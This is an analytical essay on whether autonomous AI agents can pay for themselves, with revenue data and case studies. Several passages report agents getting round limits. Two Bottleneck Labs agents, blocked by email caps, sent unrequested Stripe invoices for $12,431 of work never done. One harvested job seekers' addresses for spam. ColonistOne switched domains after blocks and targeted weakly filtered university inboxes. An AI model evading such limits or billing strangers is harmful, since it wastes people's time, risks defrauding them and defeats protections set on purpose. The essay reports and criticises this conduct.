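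The front page of build or die gives no total for revenue, but theking, its showcase agent, appears to have earned 49 cents in 26 days, from 49 paid calls at the listed price of one cent each. The agent ran 464 cycles in that time, which would have cost more than $7 at 1.6 cents each, the average for the platform's biggest spenders. Season one is now offline, and the page does not say whether the agents' finances were the reason.

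A man in Poland gave a more careful account in his application for money on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects. In August 2026 he gave an agent a server, a wallet holding 21.5 USDC and the job of paying for itself. After a month the wallet held 22.61 USDC, a gain of about $1.11. He read the balance from the blockchain because he had already found an error in his own spreadsheet. The rest of the account is self-reported, and his agent drafted much of the application.

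He estimates that the server costs about $10 a day and concludes that the agent fell short by a factor of about 125. By his own numbers the shortfall is larger, because a month at $10 a day is $300, about 270 times what the agent earned. A factor of 125 would fit only two weeks of costs. The server bill also can't have come out of the wallet, or the balance would have fallen. So the agent was never in danger of stopping for lack of money, though comparing its income with its costs is still useful.

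By his account, the agent did its work well. It made 50 submissions for bounties, which are rewards that people post for completing a task. None were rejected, and two took first place, one against 128 people. Bounties brought in all of its income, an average of just over two cents per submission, so it would need about 450 submissions a day to pay for the server. It also offered twelve small programs on Apify, a marketplace for web tools, but none had users.

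The applicant then looked for buyers elsewhere. On 21 August he went through the whole registry of services that accept x402, a protocol for paying per web request. He found 15,155 listings with combined sales of about $32,000 in 30 days, and a single gift card service accounted for 68% of that. The remaining listings averaged about 68 cents each, and the median listing made two cents a month. By 31 August the registry had shrunk to 14,441 listings. Another marketplace, OpenTask, had 290 agents selling but had never had a contract.

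He is asking for $8,000 to repeat the census by the same method and publish the results, whatever they are. Repeating it would be useful because a single count can't show whether the market is growing. He also concedes that running one agent himself can't show whether agents are unable to earn or his own is just poor at it. The registry count is better evidence on that question because it covers thousands of sellers he had nothing to do with.

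### Four kinds of income

The total money an agent receives would be a misleading measure of whether it can pay for itself, because people pay agents for different reasons. Some want the work, while others are curious about buying from an AI agent. Some give out of generosity, expecting little in return. Others are speculators who buy a crypto token linked to the agent, hoping to sell it for more.

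| Income | Amount | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Bounties won by the Manifund applicant's agent | $1.11 | Work a customer wanted |
| Calls to theking's service | About 49 cents | Work, but other agents paid, and their users had funded them |
| Sami's book | $5 | Work or novelty; the buyer's reason is unknown |
| Marc Andreessen's payment to Truth Terminal | $50,000 in Bitcoin | Gift |
| OpenLife's allowance | $15 a day | Gift, from the researchers |
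| Memecoins issued by Spore.fun's agents | Varies with the market | Speculation |

Only income from work shows whether an agent can support itself. Gifts depend on how many generous people hear about the agent, and each agent would receive little if a million asked. Money from speculators can disappear even when the agent's behavior hasn't changed. Qu and colleagues note that most of the earlier crypto agents relied on a single source of money, usually a memecoin, and that a change in platform policy could cut it off.

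Novelty is a harder case. People have always made a living by being unusual, and an agent that sells its strangeness gives customers something they want. But the iLands user who paid $50 for one agent's account of its existence probably won't buy the same answer from fifty others. The agent that manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, similarly predicted that novelty would bring people in only once. It made the prediction in *On Running a Real Business*, a post written 13 days after the start.

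Asking whether a customer would have paid an ordinary software company the same price for the same thing often shows whether they paid for the work or for the novelty of buying from an AI. They would for a check on whether a website is online. They probably wouldn't for Sami's book about living AI, since most of its appeal is that Sami wrote it. By this standard, the clearest earned income in the table is $1.11.

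Tiphis, the account that posts as an agent on Conway Cloud, has published advice listing four "Revenue Models That Actually Work". The main one is writing articles that earn tips. The advice includes no earnings figures for any of the four and ends with a request for a tip.

### Ability, cost and access

Each possible cause of failure has a different remedy, so it helps to look at cases where somebody has already removed one of them.

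A year ago, agents' lack of ability would have been enough to explain why they didn't earn enough to pay for themselves. The Remote Labor Index measures how well agents do paid freelance work. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, run the test, which has 240 projects that freelancers completed for money on the hiring site Upwork. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the projects' median price as $200 and the median time a person needed as 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

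*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The best score reached 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. By 10 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen reported in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The next two models were Claude Opus 5.5, at 21.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 20.8%.

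Qu and colleagues, writing in April, used the 2.5% figure to help explain why no agent yet supported itself. That explanation is now much weaker. They also cited the index as an example of agents doing freelance jobs on Upwork, which makes the test sound closer to earning a living than it is. No client hired or paid the agents. The testers gave them a finished brief and all the files, allowed up to 24 hours for each project, and paid for the computing. The index also leaves out projects that involve talking to the client.

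Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that tasks like these are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job. Hong (2026), their colleague at the research institute Epoch AI, later tested six models on real tasks from the institute's own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong found that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

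To support itself, an agent must also find work. Masumori and colleagues observe that a model that competently solves the problems it is given is much weaker at finding problems whose solution would keep it running. That fits the Manifund case, where the agent did well on tasks people had already posted but sold nothing it had devised itself. Newer models may be better at this. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes asking Fable 5.2 for a business that would make $20,000 a year. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment salespeople about upcoming parks and water projects. It read public agendas from 201 local governments for the first issues. The plan is more sensible than most of the survival agents' plans, but it doesn't show that salespeople will subscribe.

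Limited access to online services may be a second reason agents earn so little. Masumori and colleagues report that sign-up forms, phone verification, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs) and unreliable logins repeatedly stopped their agents. An agent has no legal identity, so it can't open most of the accounts through which people get paid. A person can lend it a name and phone number, as the OpenLife researchers in effect did, but the agent then depends on that person even if it doesn't need their money. These barriers are probably a large part of why agents try to sell to each other over x402, where they don't have to give a name but there are very few buyers.

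However, removing the barriers has not been enough. Bottleneck Labs gave its agents ordinary bank accounts and still reported zero revenue. Andon Market removes more of the barriers, because a company, Andon Labs, serves as the agent's legal person. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the agent, called Luna, received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. It hired staff but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large unnecessary orders.

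The shop opened around 1 April 2026, and its total revenue was only $2,000 at some point that spring, according to *When an AI agent opens a new store*. Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said there that Luna can do each of the basic tasks but may lack something strategic. A few weeks is very early to judge a shop, and Andon Labs didn't expect to make money from it. The company described the shop as a controlled experiment, according to AI Directory's *Andon Labs opens San Francisco store managed by AI agent Luna*.

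Andon Labs supplied the capital and runs the agent, Luna, so the company presumably also pays for the computing, perhaps with help from Anthropic. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the shop as Anthropic-backed. If Luna had to pay for its own model, the shop's sales would have to cover stock, wages and rent before any money was left for computing.

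The two companies also put an AI-run vending machine in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, with instructions to make a profit. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) says that people soon manipulated it. The companies presumably paid for the model here too. If customers can persuade a machine to give up its profit margin, the problem is the machine's ability, and free computing would not solve it.

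The third possible explanation, the cost of inference, clearly limits how long agents can run. The build or die agent, which spent $11 a day, would probably have lasted months on a cheap model. But the Manifund agent earned so little that even a tenfold cut in its costs would have left it far short. The agents in these cases all lacked buyers. Better models and easier sign-ups might help agents find some, but so far there is little sign of unmet demand for what they sell.

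### Whether one profitable niche would be enough

Qu and colleagues counter this pessimism by arguing that an agent only needs to make enough money in one narrow field or in occasional good periods. They expect more such opportunities as models become more efficient and computing gets cheaper. They conclude that economic difficulty may delay self-funding agents but does not rule them out.

This is logically correct, and the sums can be small. By build or die's estimate, a lightly active agent on a cheap model can run for as little as $3 a month. One sale of a $5 book each month would cover that, whereas an agent that costs $15 a day needs three sales every day. But the median x402 listing brings in two cents a month, so the cheap agent would need 150 such listings to cover its costs.

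The most encouraging example Qu and colleagues cite is a LinkedIn post by Luis Benavides, whose agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is around ten cents a post, and $200 a week would pay for a fairly busy agent. But the account covers only one week and comes from the person who built the agent, and the income came through a platform that could stop paying for machine-written posts.

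Freelance work offers a better test, because the Remote Labor Index supplies prices and success rates. For a single job, the break-even condition is roughly:

> success rate × price ≥ cost of the attempt

In July the Center for AI Safety capped spending at $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for other models. The table is based on three assumptions: an agent spends the full cap, the same caps still apply to the newer models, and a client pays nothing for work below the freelancer's standard. The higher price, $632.60, is the average for the index.

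| Model | Success rate | Price of the job | Expected income | Cost at the cap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (July) | 15.8% | $200 | $31.60 | $150 | Loss of $118.40 |
| Opus 5.5 (November) | 21.3% | $200 | $42.60 | $50 | Loss of $7.40 |
| Fable 5.2 (November) | 41.3% | $200 | $82.60 | $150 | Loss of $67.40 |
| Fable 5.2 (November) | 41.3% | $632.60 | $261.26 | $150 | Profit of $111.26 |

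The agent loses money at the cap on a typical $200 job. If it took every kind of job, its earnings would depend on the average price, which is high enough for it to make a profit, provided it succeeded on expensive jobs as often as on cheap ones. That condition may be close to true, since the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall on projects that took people longer.

The costs in the table may also be too high, because the testers chose caps that most projects would not reach. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2's price as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Reading five million tokens and writing one million would cost $80, slightly less than the $82.60 the model could expect to earn from a $200 job.

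If the agent also had to pay $10 a day for a server, the $111 profit from one average-priced job would keep it running for eleven days. Based on ability and inference cost alone, the best model may already be close to paying for itself.

The sum leaves out what it takes to get that job. Somebody has to hire the agent, and it would disappoint nearly six clients in ten. The index counts only the computing cost of a failed project, but a freelancer with that record would soon struggle to find clients at any price. The agent could take only the jobs it does well, but agents may be poor judges of which those are. An AI system that the Center for AI Safety used to grade the projects passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators passed 6.25%.

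Cheaper models don't necessarily help either, because clients can rent them too. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) reports that Upwork's managers see AI reducing demand for contracts of $500 or less, which would include the typical job in the index. It cites figures from the data firm Vollna showing that postings for writing jobs fell by 32% in 2025 and postings for translation jobs fell by 20%. Contracts for generative AI and creative work grew by 90% in the year to early 2026, but average income per contract fell by 13%. The jobs that agents do best include writing reports and making simple images, which a client can now have a chatbot do without hiring anyone.

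The agent therefore needs a niche where it adds something to the model it rents. It might supply data that customers would find tedious to collect, as the newsletter about park projects would, or keep watch around the clock, like the agent that checks websites. Ordinary software companies already make money in many such niches, so an agent would have to find one they have overlooked or serve customers more cheaply than they do.

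Qu and colleagues' reply also points to occasional profits, but these help only if the agent's money lasts until the next one. An agent with $30 in reserve and a $10-a-day server has three days to find its next customer. If it could give up the server between jobs, the $30 would last much longer, but something else would have to detect a new customer and restart the agent.

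## What happens to strangers when agents look for customers

The quickest way for an agent to find customers is usually to email people who have never heard of it. The best-documented cases are the two trials by Bottleneck Labs, in which the eight agents sent strangers thousands of emails and dozens of bills for work nobody had ordered. The agents brought in no money from outsiders.

### One app and a day to grow it

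In the July run, Bottleneck Labs put Saul, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, in charge of an iPhone app called GutCheck. Saul had a Mac mini with full administrator rights, a new email address, $250 in a bank account, $100 on a virtual Visa card and unlimited use of the model.

Saul first checked the app's cash, users and subscriptions. It found several things to improve in the code, but decided its time would be better spent finding users. It then spent most of the day looking for somewhere to promote the app. Bot detectors and trouble with browsers kept it from posting on sites like Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors stopped it from setting up ads with Apple or Meta.

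So Saul decided to buy users. It set up a $99.50 campaign on TestFi, a user-testing service, for 50 people to try the app, and gave them an incentive to pay for it. Some of the company's own money would then have come back as apparent sales. But the number of users rose only from 61 to 66, and revenue stayed at zero.

Saul also sent a lot of email to the app's users on TestFlight, Apple's service for trying out unfinished apps, who had presumably agreed to test GutCheck at some point. It also contacted Jeffrey Roberts, who had no connection with the app. Roberts founded a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, and Saul asked him whether it could promote GutCheck on the group's forum. He agreed within a few hours. When an anti-bot check stopped Saul from posting, it asked Roberts to post the message himself, and he agreed to that too. This was some of the politest outreach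 in either run because Saul asked first and allowed for a refusal, but a stranger still ended up marketing the app for free.

In the last 12 hours before the deadline, Saul changed the app's price six times. It started with a discounted plan at $4.99 a year and ended by making the app free, which helps the user count but gives up revenue.

Bottleneck Labs reported a loss of $447 in the headline of its post, but the agent's cash fell by only $99.50, from $350 to $250.50, which is exactly what the testers cost. The other $347 or so is probably the cost of inference, because the company added that cost to the money that left the agents' accounts when it calculated its loss in the second run. If so, the company spent about $3.50 on inference for every dollar Saul spent on the business.

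### Seven agents told to make money

Bottleneck Labs gave each of the seven agents in the August run a Mac mini, an email address and web browsing tools, in addition to its $300. Each agent also had an account with Stripe, which takes payments and sends invoices for businesses. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

The exact inference cost in the table comes from etailment, a German trade site, which summarises a report by the technology site Golem. The July figure is the estimate given above.

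| | July run | August run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1 | 7 |
| Time limit | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Cash at the start | $350.00 | $2,100.00 |
| Cash at the end | $250.50 | $1,740.20 |
| Inference cost | About $347 | $2,833.35 |
| Model tokens read | 320.7 million | 274 million |
| Tool calls | 1,129 | 27,053 |
| Revenue from outsiders | $0 | $0 |

The August agents sent 2,797 emails. Their websites attracted 11 genuine visitors, none of whom became a user. The only payment any agent received was $5 that it paid itself, which Bottleneck Labs did not count as revenue. Together the seven agents read less text in three days than Saul had read in one, perhaps because almost all of them chose to sleep most of the time.

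### From free audits to invoices

Quinn, an agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, billed strangers for the largest sums. It came to do this in small steps.

It first built CodeProbe, a paid service that checks the quality of code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. It then wrote several free reports on public projects and emailed them to the owners, as many human salespeople would. A programmer, Vinh Nguyen, wrote on X that he had found CodeProbe useful, but he posted this in exchange for a free audit.

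Quinn then reached the sending limit of its email provider, Inkbox. It bought a subscription to a second provider, Mailjet, and sent another 113 emails before Mailjet temporarily blocked the account.

With both routes closed, Quinn turned to its Stripe account. When a business finalises an invoice, Stripe emails it to the customer. In its recorded reasoning, Quinn called this "a delivery mechanism I fully control" and noted that messages from Stripe are likely to arrive and don't count towards its own email limits. Quinn considered whether sending an unrequested invoice was too aggressive, but decided that because these people had already received a free audit, billing them for a more thorough one was "a legitimate sales action."

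Quinn sent 50 invoices for between $49 and $599 each, totaling $12,350. Bottleneck Labs reports that Quinn had not done the work it billed for.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always reliably explain why it acts, but here it fits the order of events well. Quinn seems to have used invoices only because they would get through, so its purpose may have been closer to advertising than to fraud. The recipients couldn't have known that. They got a bill from a well-known payment company, and anyone who shared a project with others would first have had to find out whether a colleague had ordered an audit.

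Some people pay small bills without checking them. If one recipient had paid $49 by mistake, that payment would have been the experiment's only outside revenue, and an agent that looked only at its balance could not have distinguished it from a sale.

### Grok and the job seekers

G.R. Hawk, the agent running on xAI's Grok 4.5, chose to sell résumé rewrites because it expected people to pay for them immediately. It named the service ApplyBoost and looked for customers on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, in a recurring thread called "Who wants to be hired?" Job seekers leave their email addresses there so employers can reach them. G.R. Hawk collected the addresses and offered each person a free keyword check and a paid rewrite.

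Bottleneck Labs gives two figures for how many addresses it took. The figure in the summary at the top of the post is about 780, from Hacker News "threads", and the figure in the fuller account is 373, from a single thread. Most likely, 780 is the total from several threads, including the 373 from that one. The smaller number is safer to quote for the thread that the post describes.

Some recipients answered "STOP" or "stop spamming me". One asked on Hacker News whether anyone else was getting these emails, and reported receiving about three a day. Recipients can't all have received that many for long, because three emails each to 780 people would be 2,340 a day, and all seven agents sent only 2,797 during the run.

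These people had just advertised for work, so they had to open messages from unknown senders, any of whom could be an employer. The thread is also useful only as long as people are willing to leave an address in it, so a few agents like this one could spoil it for employers and job seekers who never received the spam.

When G.R. Hawk reached the limit at its own email provider, it turned to the same workaround as Quinn. It wrote that Stripe would deliver invoices by email and that "this bypasses our email!" Its invoices came to $81, bringing the two agents' total to $12,431. The agents used models from different companies, so the workaround is probably not a quirk of one model, though both had the same tools and prompt.

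### What the operators noticed and undid

Bottleneck Labs found out about the invoices when people who had received Quinn's spam wrote to complain. It then stopped the run and cancelled every invoice. Revenue was zero, so nobody had paid one. The company also stopped G.R. Hawk after learning of the complaints about ApplyBoost, and it disabled the agents' email addresses and linked accounts.

The response was quick once it began, but it depended on the victims raising the alarm. After the July run, Bottleneck Labs had written that giving Saul an email account "might have been a mistake," yet a month later it gave email accounts to seven agents. Either nobody reviewed the agents' messages before they were sent, or the review failed to stop the invoices. Cancelling the invoices ended the financial risk to the recipients, but they had already lost time. The company has since decided to run its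 future experiments only in simulation, according to etailment. That removes the risk to strangers, but simulated customers can't show whether real ones would buy anything.

etailment reports that the company considers all of these systems unfit to run a business by themselves and sees the results as genuine misalignment, meaning that the models pursued their goal across social, legal or commercial limits. At least two of them plainly did. It is much harder to say how often they would do it again, because the company ran each model once. If the seven runs were a random sample of how such agents behave, two cases of false billing would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 4% to 71%. And because the company halted the two worst agents early, the totals for emails and invoices are lower than they would have been after a full 72 hours.

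The other agents did less harm to strangers. An agent on Meta's Muse 1.2 ran into spam filters while promoting its own résumé service. According to etailment, it then ordered 6,000 fake page views through a bot-traffic service's free trial and did nothing for more than 50 hours. The fake views mostly distorted the agent's own statistics.

GPT 5.6 Sol, again under the name Saul, offered to repair companies' landing pages, the web pages where visitors arrive from an ad. It sent 20 messages, got no replies, and tried advertising instead. It spent $58 and got one $19 order, which the customer never paid for. etailment counted 48 unique visitors, but Bottleneck Labs recognises only 11 genuine ones for all seven agents, so most of the 48 were probably bots. The same model had sent far more email in July, when it had a different job and a shorter deadline, so a single run is weak evidence of how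 a given model treats strangers.

The prompt, which pushed the agents to make money quickly and included no limits, may explain the mass emails. It is a weaker excuse for the invoices, because an employee who got only that instruction from a new boss would still know not to bill people for work they hadn't ordered.

The company did not run a comparison group with a different prompt, although it could easily have done so. It could have given the same seven models the same tools and added one sentence telling them not to contact anyone who had not asked to hear from them. If that had stopped the spam and the invoices, operators would have a simple remedy. If the agents had found reasons to ignore the sentence, as Quinn found reasons to send its invoices, the problem would be more serious than the existing runs can show.

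### ColonistOne's letters to researchers

An agent can burden strangers even if nobody has told it to make money. Jack Parnell, a software developer in Norfolk, England, runs an agent called ColonistOne on a Claude Opus model. In February he gave it the job of marketing The Colony, a social network for AI agents, and let it have an email address and a GitHub account. Hindustan Times' *Strange new world*, an interview with Parnell and the agent, reports that ColonistOne sent 2,150 emails between 1 June and 3 September.

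In around 50 of these letters, the agent pitched stories to journalists. Nearly all the rest went to researchers, in fields as different as ecology and philosophy. According to the agent, it began each letter to a researcher with something that had gone wrong in its own work, then asked whether it had merely reinvented a result from the researcher's field and, if not, what it should read.

The emails had little to do with ColonistOne's job of marketing a social network. Parnell, its operator, hadn't asked for them or forbidden them, and he says he let them continue because he wanted the agent to have creative autonomy.

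The agent defends the letters fairly well. It says that it sold nothing in them, stated plainly that an AI had written them, sent them to named people about their own research, and never wrote again to anyone who objected. About 60 researchers replied, a little under 3%. Some told it in detail that it was wrong, which the agent says is the most useful thing anyone can do for it. Others were angry or told it to stop.

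One professor complained to Parnell directly. The agent then emailed the professor, criticising this as the wrong "escalation strategy". This email seems worse than the original letter. Someone who complains to an operator about a machine should be able to expect a reply from the operator, and getting one from the machine instead is likely to make them less willing to complain next time.

Parnell pays ColonistOne's running costs of about $80 to $100 a month, and it works only when he starts a session, so it isn't part of a survival economy. Its emails show that heavy outreach can come from an agent under no pressure to earn anything. The agent is a less reliable source on the details because its session logs disappear after 30 days. When Hindustan Times asked why the letters had stopped in September, the agent could say only that its notes contained no decision to stop and no order from Parnell.

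### Why a limit doesn't stop an agent

ColonistOne has also had trouble getting its messages delivered. *An anti-AI bot just permanently domain-blocked my marketing outreach* describes a pitch to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers. The post was published under a human name, Easton, but according to its text, ColonistOne wrote it. A bot at the newsletter replied that "if an AI wrote an email, expect AI to read it at most" and that it had blocked the sender's entire domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign.

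The agent had acquired that domain because Gmail had refused mail from The Colony's own domain, which had a poor reputation. It configured the new domain to pass the usual checks on senders. After the newsletter's refusal, the agent listed places where unsolicited email still works. It put university addresses first, reasoning that universities filter for spam but mostly don't check whether an AI wrote a message.

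The agent held back five more pitches it was about to send. It announced that it would write only to people who had contacted it first, because unsolicited email no longer worked for its bigger targets. Easton's post is undated, so it may have come before or after most of the letters to researchers. Either way, the list ranks recipients by how weak their defences are. An agent that follows such a list will write most to the people who are easiest to reach, who may not be the people most likely to want its email.

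Quinn, G.R. Hawk and ColonistOne all looked for another route when they were blocked. Operators value the same persistence when the obstacle is something like a broken payment card, so bad character in the models is not the whole explanation. In July, Bottleneck Labs praised Saul for "creatively bypassing major blockers". When Saul couldn't get the security code for its virtual card, it tried a second card, then a bank transfer, and then emailed the testing service to ask for payment instructions.

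An email limit can look to an agent much like the failed card, because one tool returns an error and another might still work. But the card failed by accident, while email providers limit sending on purpose, partly to protect recipients and partly because other companies will start to reject a provider's mail if too much of it is spam. An error message may not explain this. An agent that understood the reason for the limit would see that it applies equally to sending through a second provider or sending a stack of invoices. Quinn came close when it asked whether an invoice was too aggressive, but it treated this as a question of sales technique.

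### A sum in recipients' time

When only people wrote personal emails to strangers, the time they spent was a sign that the message might be worth reading. Agents have made that sign unreliable. In *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, JayJay describes leaving one comment on 18 August about a program called DB Pro, in a thread of more than a thousand comments. Two agents found the comment, read the program's website, tracked down an email address and wrote to offer competitor research and marketing help. Both admitted to being AI, but the recipient still had to read far enough to find out.

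Agents can also send messages very quickly. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* reports that one agent sent six emails within a minute.

By a rough estimate, the agents used up about $950 of strangers' time and earned no revenue. This assumes that each of the August agents' 2,797 emails took 30 seconds to open, identify and delete (about 23 hours in total), that each of Quinn's 50 unexpected invoices took ten minutes to deal with (about eight hours), and that an hour is worth $30. The real figure could be lower, since emails in a spam folder waste nobody's time, or higher, since an angry recipient may spend an hour on a public complaint.

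The same assumptions show why an agent might carry on even if it did make the occasional sale. From the agent's point of view, sending one more email is worthwhile if:

> chance of a sale × profit per sale > cost of sending

A fair test would include the person at the other end:

> chance of a sale × profit per sale > cost of sending + value of the recipient's time

Suppose an email costs the agent one cent to send and Quinn's $49 audit costs almost nothing to carry out. The agent makes a profit if more than one email in 4,900 leads to a sale. To also make up for the 30 seconds each recipient loses, valued at 25 cents, it would need about one sale per 190 emails. This second threshold is slightly too strict because it leaves out the buyer's benefit from the audit. Between those two rates, the agent makes a profit, but the recipients lose more than it gains. With one sale per thousand emails,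 for example, the agent would spend $10 and take in $49, while its recipients would lose $250 worth of time.

The August run cost about a dollar in inference for every email the agents sent, which may make one cent look too low, but that dollar also paid for browsing, planning and building websites. If each email took one tool call, email accounted for about a tenth of the calls. An agent that has written a program to send one message can also send it to hundreds more people for almost nothing. Charging inference to an agent's balance, as a full survival economy does, would therefore give it a reason to think less but would hardly discourage it from emailing more people.

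ColonistOne's letters were more individual and probably cost more. Even if all of Parnell's spending over those three months had gone on email, each message would have cost him no more than about 15 cents. If researchers needed one minute to read each of the 2,150 letters and decide what to do with it, they spent about 36 hours in total. If the 60 who replied took 20 minutes each, that added another 20 hours. At the same $30 an hour, their time was worth about $1,700, while Parnell spent around $300 at most on the letters. A few of the researchers may have enjoyed the exchange and not counted their time as a loss, but the agent got most of the useful answers.

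Limits on individual agents do little about this, because many agents can each stay under their limit and still write to the same person. ColonistOne was capped at 50 emails a day and averaged less than half that. Mint, citing *Nature*, reports that Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies the ethics of AI, received more than 50 messages from iLands agents in one week. Each of those agents might have written to him only once. If each of the platform's 81,000 agents emailed one stranger a month, strangers would receive about 2,700 emails a day, nearly as many as the Bottleneck agents sent in their entire August run.

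## Appeals for money in the name of survival

Bottleneck Labs' agents had no running costs to cover, so the only reason they gave strangers to pay was the product. Agents on iLands often add that they need the money to keep running. This appeal can persuade someone who has no use for the product to pay, so it matters whether the need is real and who created it.

### The company behind the emails

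Kaixin Tang founded PawLogic, which runs iLands, in 2025, according to Newmoney. PawLogic's launch announcement describes him as a former executive at the Chinese technology companies ByteDance and SenseTime, which Tangermann could not independently verify. Tang presents iLands as an experiment in whether agents can develop through constant contact with real people and a real economy. At the launch, he said that "most agents have no yesterday" because they finish a task and reset. He wanted to see what would change if their money, relationships and mistakes stayed with them.

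The app opened to the public on 27 July 2026, after a three-week beta. According to Inc. Russia, users can create an agent without programming skills by choosing its avatar, name, purpose and personality. The agent runs on a model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek, and it spends credits whenever it reasons, sends a message or uses a tool. In September the founders said about 70,000 agents were active, fewer than the 81,000 on the platform's counter.

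PawLogic says that during the beta some agents formed a mutual-aid group called Sanctuary, which pooled credits to rescue members that were close to running out and going dormant. The company later limited how much an agent could transfer in a day, and Sanctuary began recording IOUs. Another agent went dormant after spending most of its earnings on studying architecture, and others spent credits on virtual candles for it. PawLogic says it scripted none of this. The candles look more like an imitation of human mourning than a response to the agent's situation, since the credits could presumably have helped wake it.

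The agents were writing to outsiders by August. Tangermann counted more than a dozen emails to his magazine, Futurism, in the six weeks before 15 September. Ernie Smith, who writes Tedium, got more than a dozen in three days, with offers to do his research for around $25. One agent, Leo Ashford, opened its email by correcting a myth on the error page of Smith's website. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists offers to find small mistakes in out-of-print maps, to describe footage from exposed surveillance cameras, and to explain what an AI agent is.

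Some agents asked for things other than money. One asked Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, for data on possibly fraudulent research papers. It identified itself as an AI and promised not to pass the data on. According to Inc. Russia, Barnett refused because he couldn't tell where the data would end up or who would benefit.

By 15 September, Tang had apologised to the philosopher Jeff Sebo, who had received dozens of these emails, and the platform had added an unsubscribe link. Koebler confirmed that the link can stop all email from iLands. Tang also said the company was reviewing rate limits, ways for recipients to stop contact, and "cross-agent deduplication", which would keep many agents from writing to the same person. Deduplication would probably have helped Sebo most, because he would get 50 emails even if only one agent in 1,600 wrote to him and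 each wrote only once.

### Pip's email to Henry Shevlin

On 9 September, Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind who works on AI ethics, received an email from Pip, an iLands agent that said it was about 12 days old. Smartmania's *AI agent chtěl začít vydělávat*, a Czech account of the case, reports that Pip asked for small paid jobs and said it was not asking for help. Pip offered photorealistic portraits, character illustrations, voice recordings and web research, and wanted advice on where to find customers.

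Pip also wrote that it had enough credits for about two and a half months, so by its own account it faced no emergency and was looking for work early. If it had spent credits at a steady rate and earned nothing yet, it must have started with nearly three months of credits, which its creator or PawLogic had supplied.

Pip said it had picked Shevlin because of his research on machine minds and on relationships between people and AI. It cited his remark that a thoughtful email from an autonomous agent would have seemed like science fiction a few years earlier. Shevlin had already received such an email from a different agent. He posted about it, and more agents that had seen the post wrote to him, according to Fast Company Middle East. The first agent's builder, a Stanford student called Alexander Yue, took about a month to come forward. Yue had written the agent in 306 lines of code, given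 it a finite credit balance and told it to decide "what it wants to do." The agent found that its resources were limited, turned to philosophy papers and began emailing researchers.

Shevlin posted about Pip on X the same day. *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (Bronsdon, 2026) reported that the post had 1.19 million views. Shevlin told Sky News that he found the email strange but charming, and was more surprised by how many people hadn't realised an AI could contact someone on its own.

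Then Pip got work. *Un agent AI de doar 12 zile și-a căutat singur de muncă*, from Romania's A1.ro, relays iLands' claim that Pip took in $70 within 48 hours and had another $56 on the way. The first customer paid $20 for a web page, and the other $50 was for the account of what existing as an AI agent is like.

The accounts disagree about who paid the $50. Newmoney, following iLands, says that one user saw Shevlin's post and offered the $20 job, and that another user paid the $50 a day later. Smartmania says that Shevlin paid it, for two pages on what Pip had done so far and how it saw itself. The Lithuanian article *DI agentas savarankiškai kreipėsi į Kembridžo profesorių, ieškodamas mokamo darbo*, on Diena.lt, also says that Shevlin commissioned a two-page autobiography. Shevlin was probably the customer, because the descriptions of the job match so well.

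### What the customers were buying

iLands' account attributes the whole $70 to one email and one post about it, regardless of who paid the $50. Pip had advertised portraits, voice recordings and research, but the larger of the two payments was for an account of Pip itself. Conor Bronsdon, who found Pip through Shevlin's thread, paid $8 for a similar account, a small sum for a subject that a million people had just seen. He turned it into an issue of his newsletter, which carried an advertisement for a company that sells memory software for AI agents.

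By contrast, Yun, an iLands agent that wrote to Futurism in September, said it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 from outside the platform, and that its service listing had attracted no orders in 26 days. The obvious difference between Yun and Pip is that hardly anybody had heard of Yun, but there is only one of each, and they may have differed in many other ways.

Publicity on Pip's scale can't support many agents. The post brought in at most $126, or about 11 cents per thousand views. At that rate, 80,000 agents would need about 95 billion views in total to earn $126 each.

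Human businesses need publicity too, and $20 for a web page may be an ordinary bargain between a customer and a supplier who had trouble finding each other. That explanation would be much more convincing if the same customers came back, or if people who had never seen the post started buying portraits. Other agents on the platform also offer their own situation for sale. Koebler received pitches that included "an agent's view of the agent labor market" and an offer to be interviewed for a story about agents "as creatures rather than products." Another had the subject line "AI agents are selling; almost nobody's buying".

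PawLogic probably gained more from the episode than Pip did, because Shevlin's post advertised its platform for free. This gives PawLogic a reason to present Pip as a success, and the figures for Pip's earnings come from PawLogic. It is not evidence that the company arranged the email.

### Yun's portrait and a public balance

Yun told Futurism in an email that its budget "drains with every action", which made looking for work "a survival mechanic for me." The email was otherwise fairly considerate. Yun identified itself as an AI agent and said it had not pitched to one outlet because that outlet has a policy against AI-written submissions.

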